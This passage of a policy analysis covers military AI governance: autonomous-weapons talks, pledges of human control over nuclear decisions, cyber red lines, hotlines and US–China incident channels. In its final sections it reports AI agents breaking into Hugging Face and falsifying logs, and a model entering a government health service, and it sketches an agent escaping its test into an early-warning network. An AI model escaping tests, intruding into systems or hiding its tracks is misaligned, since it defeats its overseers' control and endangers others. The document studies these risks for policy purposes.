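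The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts must now write the instrument itself rather than a list of its possible elements. They also have less time than the United States wanted. But the result can become a protocol only if the parties agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States could still block it in 2028. The mandate also no longer mentions prohibitions, so supporters of the two-part approach will have to argue for it again.

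### Binding rules, voluntary rules or a separate treaty

Supporters of binding rules argue that national policies are too easy to change. The Pentagon, for example, must now review Directive 3000.09 every year. Austria warned in September that many national approaches could undermine the law, and New Zealand said that a treaty would create common standards. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) adds that states should act before armies build these weapons into their normal practice. Once they do, plans, training and contracts would give officers and companies reasons to resist a ban.

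Singapore raised the most practical objection, doubting that a treaty could be effective without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons, though it would like robust binding rules eventually. India feared that strict rules could hold back legitimate research and stigmatise new technology. Both countries wanted more technical work first. Responding to the American timetable, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. But some earlier treaties were agreed quickly partly because the states that opposed them stayed away, so her reply does not fully answer Singapore's objection.

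Voluntary rules are quicker to write and update than a treaty, and they can cover kinds of AI that a weapons treaty would leave out. The United States proposed in September that states exchange information on how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons. It called this a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting forces. India similarly wanted governments to compare how they carry out the agreed principles at home. Either exchange would give rivals more to examine than the current voluntary texts do. But a government can leave a voluntary arrangement without notice or penalty, as the summits on military AI have shown.

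Some states may now look for a way around the consensus rule, and Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention. As Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains, this article lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The campaign counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate, only one more than the 65 needed for a majority of the 128 parties. Some of them may be willing to negotiate in the expert group but unwilling to bypass Russia. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, which was by consensus, so one objector could probably still block it.

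States could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention. They agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, without the major military powers. They could also negotiate under the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. It approved the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a conference. South Africa and South Korea, which disagree about how urgently to negotiate, both warned against splitting the talks between forums.

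The mine ban shows the value and the weakness of a treaty of this kind. Most countries joined, many destroyed their stockpiles, and some states outside it also used mines less. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia, which the treaty did not bind. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure to leave, perhaps sooner, since Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of drones with some autonomous functions.

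### What each option would do for stability

A treaty could protect many civilians but have almost no effect on the risk of nuclear war. The ICRC's proposed ban concerns weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. A nuclear power worries more about software that finds its missile launchers or gives its rival's leaders mistaken warnings or bad advice. These systems are not weapons, so they fall outside the Geneva talks. A protocol to a convention on conventional weapons would also be unlikely to cover Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone.

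The talks cover the launcher-hunting drone, but the proposed rules might improve it without making it less threatening. Requiring it to be predictable and to attack only military targets would reduce accidental civilian deaths but give China more reason to fear it. Limits on how long and how widely it could search would protect civilians and also help stability, by making it harder to hunt a force spread across a large country.

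Rules could also reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. Suppose American and Chinese autonomous vessels are patrolling near each other and one misclassifies a sudden turn as an attack. If each vessel may fire only at certain targets inside a known area, and an operator can stop it quickly, the mistake is less likely to lead to wider fighting. This benefit depends on both countries accepting the rules. The September text no longer includes the requirements that would help most, such as predictability.

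A binding treaty could deter cheating if a state that broke it faced consequences. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state scores 4 for mutual restraint, 5 for undetected cheating and 2 for detected cheating, so it gains nothing on average by cheating once the chance of detection reaches about 33 per cent. If a state caught breaking a treaty also lost 2 points through sanctions and the loss of partners, it would score 0, and a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough. If it lost only half a point for breaking a voluntary promise, the chance would have to be about 29 per cent.

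The difference between 20 and 29 per cent supports binding rules, but in both cases somebody must be able to detect cheating. None of the proposals discussed in November would have inspectors examine another country's weapons software. The penalty may also be smaller than the example assumes. Russia has already lost much of its trade with the West, so the threat of further sanctions would have less effect on it than on China.

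If none of the great powers joined, a separate treaty would barely change their calculations about one another. It could still make autonomous weapons harder to export and discourage allies from hosting them. It could also divide an alliance, for example if a European member could not lawfully take part in an operation that relied on American autonomous drones. Russia might welcome that. A government whose main aim is to protect civilians in smaller wars may still find the treaty well worth these drawbacks.

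The consensus rule hinders the protection of civilians more than it hinders stability between great powers. A treaty without Russia could still protect civilians if enough other armies, arms makers and buyers changed their behaviour. But two nuclear rivals can't reassure each other through a treaty that neither has joined, however many other states have. The Geneva talks are one of the few places where American, Russian and Chinese officials regularly discuss autonomous weapons with legal and military experts present, and all three governments say they want the talks to continue.

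Such exchanges are useful only if governments share something more informative than the phrase "human control". Each government could explain whether its uncrewed vessels may fire without a person's approval, how an operator recalls one that has lost contact, and what software changes would require a new review. These answers would reveal some military practice, and a rival could not be sure they were true, but they would still help a Chinese or American officer judge whether a drone's sudden attack was more likely to be an order or a malfunction. The experts could begin these exchanges in 2027, before they settle whether their instrument will be legally binding.

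## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

Outside the Geneva talks, the United States and China have both already said that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. American officials wrote the first version of this pledge in 2022, and later versions changed what it covers.

### How the pledge spread

In 2021 an American advisory commission led by Eric Schmidt recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States promise not to let AI make those decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalls that Pentagon staff found the idea weird because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI do that. He thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had bigger things to argue about. In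 the review, the Biden administration promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

France, Britain and the United States made a similar promise in a joint working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions about using nuclear weapons.

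Washington then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China, according to Pranay Vaddi, who was the senior arms control official on Joe Biden's National Security Council. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi counts it as a win that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, though he doesn't call it an agreement. McGuire adds that China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy. But the sentence is much narrower than the 2022 American statement, because it doesn't mention the information behind a decision or the steps that carry it out.

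Congress included a policy statement in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Under this policy, the Pentagon's use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. An earlier bill, which Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023, would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

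It is less clear how firmly the Trump administration stands behind the 2024 sentence. Trump and Xi reportedly discussed human control in November 2026, but over autonomous weapons rather than nuclear decisions. Biden's officials had also banned using AI to remove humans from nuclear decisions, in a framework that accompanied his 2024 memorandum on national security. Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026, so the ban survives only if newer rules preserve it. The policy statement in the 2025 act does not depend on the memorandum.

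### The General Assembly's resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, states the principle most broadly. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any AI in them, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice, and to promise that such systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands".

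According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution on 1 December 2025, 9 voted against it and 44 abstained. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, although it quotes approvingly from the pledges of four of them.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) collects states' objections to the resolution. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how much states disclose about them. Mennesson and Harjani infer that the nuclear powers also wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour. That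 is plausible, because a state that has promised only to keep the final decision in human hands would have to explain much more under a rule about the whole system.

The American vote also fits a wider dislike of UN rules on AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. It had supported a similar text in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Neither American objection is an argument for letting machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

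Russia argued that the Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. This too is an objection to the forum. But Russia is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT from which the Assembly could not cite an affirmation of human control. Its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which implies human control in ordinary circumstances but includes no commitment about AI. Russia also inherited Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack on the leadership, and may not want to answer questions about it.

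Support for the principle has continued to grow outside this group. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reported that India, which had abstained on the resolution, endorsed the principle in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the parties' conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

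### Why this was easier to agree than other limits

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, though they have not formally committed to renouncing one. Leaders want to keep the decision to launch for themselves, and disavowing such an algorithm does not require any state to dismantle a weapon or reveal how its command system works.

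As Horowitz argued, a state that expects its submarines to survive an attack has little use for risky automation. That holds even if its rival lets a machine order launches, since copying the rival would only add errors. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust or inspect the other. By contrast, a government that gave up software for finding missile launchers could lose a military advantage.

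A weaker nuclear power might refuse to pledge human control over nuclear weapons, a promise stronger powers find easy, if it fears an attack will kill its leaders before they can respond. A law that North Korea passed in 2022 illustrates this concern. It calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, but does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so on orders given in advance.

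A pledge this easy to make is weak evidence of wider restraint, but it has some value. A later government that wanted an automated launch system would have to explain why it was abandoning a public promise, and diplomats who want to discuss harder questions with China can start from a sentence Xi has already accepted.

The Pentagon currently shows little sign of wanting what the pledge rules out. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. One exception is the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, where the department has continued to add AI, which the pledge does not forbid. McGuire considers it "profoundly wrong" to read the pledge as a ban on AI in nuclear command, and he expects AI to be very useful in detecting attacks.

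### What the pledge covers, step by step

The table shows the stages of a nuclear decision, from the first warning to the arrival of the weapon. The last two columns contain interpretations of short political texts, and the governments concerned might read those texts differently.

| Step | What software could do | US–China sentence of 2024 | American, British and French wording of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
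| Detecting an attack | Judge whether signals show a launch | Leaves open | Requires human involvement if the action is critical |
| Choosing targets | Match warheads to targets and build options | Leaves open | Requires human involvement if the action is critical |
| Advising the leader | Summarise reports and rank options | Leaves open | Requires human involvement if the action is critical |
| Deciding | Order the use of nuclear weapons | Reserves for people | Reserves for people |
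| Carrying out the order | Check codes and fire | Unclear | Requires human involvement if the action is critical |
| Delivering the weapon | Steer an uncrewed craft to its target | Leaves open | Unclear |

The 2022 wording covers more steps, but the terms "critical" and "involvement" are loose. None of the three governments has published a list of the actions it considers critical. "Involvement" could mean that an officer examines the raw radar data, or only that she passes on a warning the software has already judged to be real. In the second case, the government could claim to have kept its promise even if automation bias had made her check worthless.

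Targeting is harder to separate from the decision to use nuclear weapons than the table suggests. A leader may authorise an attack on "mobile missile forces" and leave software to pick the locations as new satellite images arrive. If one launcher has moved next to a city, or next to the command post of the only general who could order a ceasefire, the software's selection of that launcher as a target may be the most important choice of the war.

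#### Poseidon

Russia's nuclear-powered drone Poseidon shows how much can happen after the decision to use a nuclear weapon. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin announced that a submarine had released a Poseidon in a test and that the drone's reactor had started. There is little independent evidence about the drone's performance.

At 100 km/h, the Poseidon underwater drone would take 90 hours, or almost four days, to travel 9,000 km. In that time there could be a ceasefire, a change of government or a discovery that the original warning was false, but the drone might be too deep to receive an order to turn back. A ballistic missile usually cannot be recalled either, but it arrives in about half an hour, so a leader has little time to change her mind. Poseidon would also have to deal by itself with damage, nets or a pursuing submarine.

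None of this would clearly violate the 2024 sentence, even if Russia adopted it, because a person would have decided to send the drone. The American wording of 2022 is more relevant because it also covers decisions to end nuclear use, which a president cannot carry out if a weapon is out of contact. Governments could address this by requiring an uncrewed carrier to receive a second human order before it attacks and to abandon its mission if none arrives. But a rival could then stop the attack by jamming the carrier's communications, and Russia wants Poseidon largely because it expects American defences to stop other weapons.

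Uncrewed bombers raise the same question less acutely, because officers could recall them by radio during most of the flight if the link survived the war.

### A human decision among a machine's options

A leader can also keep full authority over the order and still have little control over the result. Suppose American satellite data indicate that 12 missiles are heading for missile silos in Montana and will hit in 20 minutes. A planning program compares 2,000 possible responses. Months earlier, its developers set it to discard any response that would take more than 15 minutes to begin or would destroy less than 80 per cent of the enemy's remaining launchers.

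Three responses pass both tests, and the program recommends the largest. The president instead chooses the smallest, which uses 60 warheads, and believes she has shown restraint. But the best response might have been to wait until ground radars confirmed the attack. The program had discarded that option, without anyone in the room knowing, because waiting destroys no launchers. If the satellite warning was false, she has started a nuclear war while complying with the 2024 pledge.

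She may have complied with the 2022 wording too, since people wrote the program's rules and an officer handed her the list. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such software can cause unintended escalation even if a human formally remains in control. Annett and Giordano (2026) make a similar point about AI in warfare generally in *Synthesized Command & Control*, arguing that human approval comes far too late if it is sought only once the machine has a specific strike ready.

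Human planners also narrow a president's choices. American presidents have long had to choose from war plans that officers prepared in advance, and those officers could leave out the option to wait. But officers usually spend months on such plans, and superiors can ask them why they dropped an idea. Software could rebuild the list of options within minutes during a crisis, from data that nobody has had time to review.

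Several safeguards would help. The program could always display the option to wait, along with the rules it used to exclude other options. A separate team could prepare at least one response without the program. Officers could also rehearse cases in which every option the program lists is bad. Each safeguard would take a few minutes at most, and a government could adopt them all without an agreement or any disclosure to a rival. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states should also write operational safeguards into cooperative agreements, because the broad principle alone does not make human authority meaningful. Vaddi notes that such agreements would be hard to verify, because a government would have to understand how its rival's forces use AI, which they keep secret.

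### The proposals by Sisson and Jiang

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed extending human control over nuclear weapons to also cover cyberattacks on the networks that command them. Their proposals appeared in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Both had taken part in a track-two dialogue (talks between non-official experts from rival states) that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times reported that neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

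Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival country's nuclear command networks or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered the intrusion. Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding on nuclear use by itself or attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. Jiang also wants states to protect infrastructure for energy, finance and healthcare.

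Suppose an American unit sends a program to map the computers of a Chinese supply depot. The program finds a connection to a second network, which carries data from early-warning radars, and breaks in because its instructions reward it for gaining access. Either proposal would require the unit to build the program so that it stopped at that connection and requested permission.

Neither proposal, as reported, would forbid a cyberattack on nuclear command that a person has ordered. Such an attack may be the more dangerous kind, since it would look like preparation for a first strike and might actually be one. The proposals are meant to prevent accidents, which both governments have reason to do even if they intend to keep the option of attacking deliberately.

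A rule that prevents accidental intrusions into nuclear networks, but not deliberate ones, makes any remaining intrusion more likely to be deliberate. Suppose that without the rule there would be 100 intrusions, half accidental and half deliberate. If the rule prevents 90 per cent of the accidents and none of the deliberate attacks, 55 intrusions remain, of which 50 are deliberate. A government that discovers one should then think it about 91 per cent likely to be deliberate, up from 50 per cent. The rule therefore makes it more important that a rival can explain the remaining accidents quickly, and Jiang also proposes a hotline for this.

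Jiang's third idea is a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The dialogue's own work suggests that agreeing on one could be slow. For Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), American and Chinese experts developed parallel lists rather than a single one. They added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

A useful definition of human control would have to settle particular cases. For example, an officer might approve a cyber operation in January, and the program might reach a nuclear network in March. Under a strict definition, she would control that attack only if she knew which network the program was about to enter and could stop it; under a loose one, her approval in January would be enough. The two governments might find it easier to agree on answers to ten such cases than on a one-sentence definition, particularly because the Pentagon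 avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" in its own rules.

### Secrecy, shared networks and fear of delay

Critics of such rules can point out that nobody could verify compliance. Investigators who study an intrusion may recover the code, but they can seldom tell from it whether a person ordered the attack or the program chose its target. This matters more for cyberattacks than for launch orders, because no confident nuclear power wants a machine to order a launch, but an armed service may well want software that breaks into networks faster than people can.

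Like domestic controls, a rule can prevent accidents even if other countries cannot verify it. If American commanders knew that only the president could authorise an attack on China's nuclear command, they would have reason to keep their programs well away from it, whether or not China believed the rule was in force.

Networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces are a harder problem, because a program cannot avoid nuclear command systems if its operators don't know where those systems are. American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones, and they helped warn American troops in Iraq before an Iranian missile attack in January 2020. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An attack on the network that directs conventional DF-26 strikes might therefore also cut off nuclear units, even if the attacker wanted only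 to protect an aircraft carrier.

Requiring a person to approve every cyberattack on a rival's military command networks would work better than publishing a list of protected networks. A list would tell an enemy where to attack in a war, and officers might treat everything not on it as a permitted target. Under the approval rule, the attacker would not need to know which networks carried nuclear orders. The person deciding whether to approve the attack might not know either, but could ask for more intelligence or refuse because of the doubt. The approval rule would restrict many more operations than a list, so armed forces would resist it more strongly.

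The Straits Times reported that the American and Chinese governments are both wary of anything that might slow their technology. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, while Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve dominance and insists that AI safety should not become a pretext for them. These objections mainly concern limits on developing or trading AI, and a rule about who may start a nuclear attack would limit neither.

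The delay would also be small in most cases. If a unit spends six months getting into a well-defended network, waiting an hour for approval adds about 0.02 per cent to the total time. Sisson's rule applies only to starting attacks, so software could still block intruders and isolate damaged systems at full speed. An hour would be too long only for an operation meant to disable nuclear missiles just before launch. But fear of such an operation might push the other side to launch early, so a rule that slowed such operations could make a crisis safer for both sides.

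Perry World House also argues against waiting for the technology to settle. It considers the speed of change an overstated obstacle, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough that an agreement made now would remain useful for years. Companies' testing practices and standards are partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

The red line around infrastructure looks less promising than the one around nuclear command. Power stations supply military bases as well as homes, and commanders on both sides may regard them as legitimate targets in a war. Hospitals would be a better place to start, since attacking them offers little military gain and the law of war already protects them.

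## Warning channels and incident agreements between rivals

A government that forbids autonomous attacks on nuclear networks may still cause one by accident, and must then explain it before its rival responds. It can do this through hotlines and incident agreements, which are confidence-building measures. Such measures generally rely on transparency, notification and monitoring, according to CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). For example, a government might publish its rules for drones, announce a missile test in advance or let foreign officers watch an exercise.

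Warning channels and incident agreements help rivals that want to avoid war but might misread each other. They cannot stop a government that has decided to attack, and such a government could use them to mislead its victim.

### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet leaders often waited hours for each other's messages while staff encoded, sent, decoded and translated them. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. Each had to keep its part of the link working at all times and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Leaders wrote to each other by teleprinter, each in their own language, rather than speaking by telephone. This gave translators a fixed text to work from and the recipient time to think before replying.

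The hotline was useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to the ship and not joining the war. Soviet vessels in the Mediterranean could watch where the aircraft went, so Kosygin did not have to rely on Johnson's word alone.

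The agreement did not require either leader to send messages or to be truthful in them. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline. Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although they had just killed its leader.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly followed, blocked and threatened each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which their forces had to:

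- follow the international rules on avoiding collisions and keep a safe distance from ships they were watching;
- refrain from mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship;
- keep aircraft from simulating attacks on ships or dropping objects near them;
- use agreed signals to show what they were doing;
- announce dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead.

The agreement also required the two navies to exchange information about incidents and to meet every year. At these meetings, officers who knew how ships handle could review encounters in detail and in private, without asking their national leaders to settle them. Serious incidents became less common. Better relations in the early 1970s probably contributed, but the agreement survived the much worse relations that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

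The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit how many ships the United States and the Soviet Union had or where they sailed. It also set no minimum distance between ships and did not cover submerged submarines. It could not settle political disputes either. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that the American ships had a right to sail there.

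### An agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. CNAS points out that people can follow a broad instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system follows its programming even when that no longer suits the situation. A system that works as designed may therefore do something its commander would not have wanted, which is why such an agreement is needed. By 2021, drones, most of them remotely controlled, had already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

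Rules that are harmless on their own can cause an incident when two uncrewed vessels meet. Suppose an uncrewed American patrol boat is programmed to stay 500 metres from other vessels, and an uncrewed Chinese one to inspect unfamiliar vessels from 300 metres. The American boat retreats, the Chinese boat follows, and a chase that neither navy ordered could end in waters that China claims. The chase would not have started if both navies had agreed on a distance of 500 metres.

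An agreement could also require uncrewed vessels to show a particular light, broadcast contact details for their operators and refrain from mock attacks. It could specify who may pick up a drone that is drifting or has lost contact. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later, after diplomatic protests. At yearly meetings, officers could explain whether an order, a fault or a program working correctly had caused an odd manoeuvre.

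Rivals can see distances, lights and manoeuvres from outside, so they could notice most violations without inspecting each other's code. However, a navy that knew a rival's boats always gave way could use its own boats to push them out of an area. The agreement would also do nothing about software that moves through computer networks, which rivals cannot watch from a safe distance as they can a ship.

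### The American and Chinese talks on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. Biden and Xi agreed six months later that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their governments held no second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

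Trade negotiators took up the subject again in September 2026, after diplomats had handled the Geneva talks. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

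Trump and Xi then met at the White House, and their governments described the result differently. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to AI far more capable than people. The Chinese account quoted by Lonergan emphasises continuing dialogue, jointly preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Beijing called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and also expected another exchange in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

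Bessent described the plan more fully in a New York speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in charge. They had also agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

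#### What November produced

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This covers far more than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems.

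Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled the working exchange, a separate event, for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place or published any result, though it may have happened in private. On the public evidence, the two countries have agreed to build an incident channel but have not shown that it works. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

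### Which incidents the channel would cover

Two incidents in 2026 made the need for a channel clearer. In both, an AI agent (software that carries out a task over many steps, often using other software) entered a system that nobody had told it to enter. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. OpenAI also said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Neither incident involved China or a military network.

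The American phrase "SI incidents" does not specify whether military incidents count. The trade officials who lead the dialogue are more likely to hear about an AI agent escaping from a company than about an incident involving a navy drone. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents could be accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. She thought both leaders should hear quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems.

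The armed forces have their own contacts. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that officers discussed unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The Shanghai talks resemble the yearly meetings under the 1972 agreement. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it. None of these contacts is known to deal specifically with AI. Officers would probably use the military lines if an American naval drone rammed a Chinese ship, but it is less clear who would call whom if software on a military network caused an incident.

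Tianjiao Jiang's proposed hotline could fill this gap if it connected officials who can explain military accidents. Those officials would need access to information about their armed forces' secret cyber operations, and trade negotiators normally lack that access.

### What the United States has with Russia

Washington and Moscow have no public counterpart to the new AI dialogue, but they have older arrangements that China and the United States lack. These include the hotline and the 1972 rules, which appear to remain in force, and a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Under the 1971 agreement, each side must notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or their communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not mention AI, but an AI agent inside a warning network would be interference.

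Under a 1987 agreement, both countries also set up nuclear risk reduction centres to exchange notices about matters such as missile launches. Since 2013 they have been able to use the centres for cyber incidents. Barack Obama's government did so in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning, but there is no way to know how much difference it made.

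On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. The text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals. Xi called for open communication channels and mechanisms to manage crises at the meeting, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The three-way dialogue could cover AI incidents, but nobody has announced that it will.

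### An AI agent in an early-warning network

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. In the invented case below, an American company is testing how well an AI agent finds security flaws. It is early afternoon in Washington and the middle of the night in Beijing.

| Time since the intrusion | In the United States | In China |
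|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | The agent escapes from its test and breaks into a Chinese contractor's server. Nobody notices. | The server connects to a network that carries data from early-warning radars. |
| 1 hour | Nobody has noticed yet. | Data from two radars stop arriving. Engineers isolate part of the network. |
| 3 hours | Monitoring software flags the agent's traffic, and an engineer stops it. | Investigators trace the intruder to American servers. |
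| 5 hours | The company's managers confirm the escape and report it to a federal agency. | Commanders ask permission to disperse missile launchers. |
| 8 hours | The agency decides that the incident is serious enough for a call. | Leaders still have no explanation. |
| 9 hours | The White House approves a message and sends it. | Officials compare it with their own records. |

#### Who notices and who reports

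The Chinese engineers notice the intrusion first, but their leaders may hesitate to ask Washington about it. Asking would reveal that the server matters and, if the intrusion was deliberate, warn the attackers that China had found them. A duty like the one in the American–Soviet agreement of 1971 would help, because it requires the victim to report interference with its warning systems. China would already have promised to make such reports, so making one would be less of an admission.

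In the United States, the company knows about the escape six hours before the message goes out. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing reporting laws are poorly suited to this case. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, for example, gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, and even 24 hours would be too long here. The company's lawyers might also conclude that it did not have to report a break-in at a foreign contractor that injured no one.

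Nearly all the possible time savings would come from changes inside the United States, to the company's monitoring and the government's procedures. A faster hotline that got the message to Beijing in one minute instead of ten would save only nine minutes out of nine hours. A requirement to report within an hour, and a duty officer who could send a first notice within 15 minutes without asking the White House, would cut the nine hours to a little over four. If the company's software also caught the escape after 15 minutes instead of three hours, the notice could go out an hour and a half after the escape, soon after the radar data stopped.

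Likewise, if a Chinese company's agent entered an American warning network, Beijing could explain it only after the company told a regulator and the regulator told someone with permission to contact Washington. In a rigid hierarchy, each may prefer to wait for instructions. If the agent belonged to a secret military unit in either country, the officials running the channel might be the last to find out.

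#### What should trigger a call

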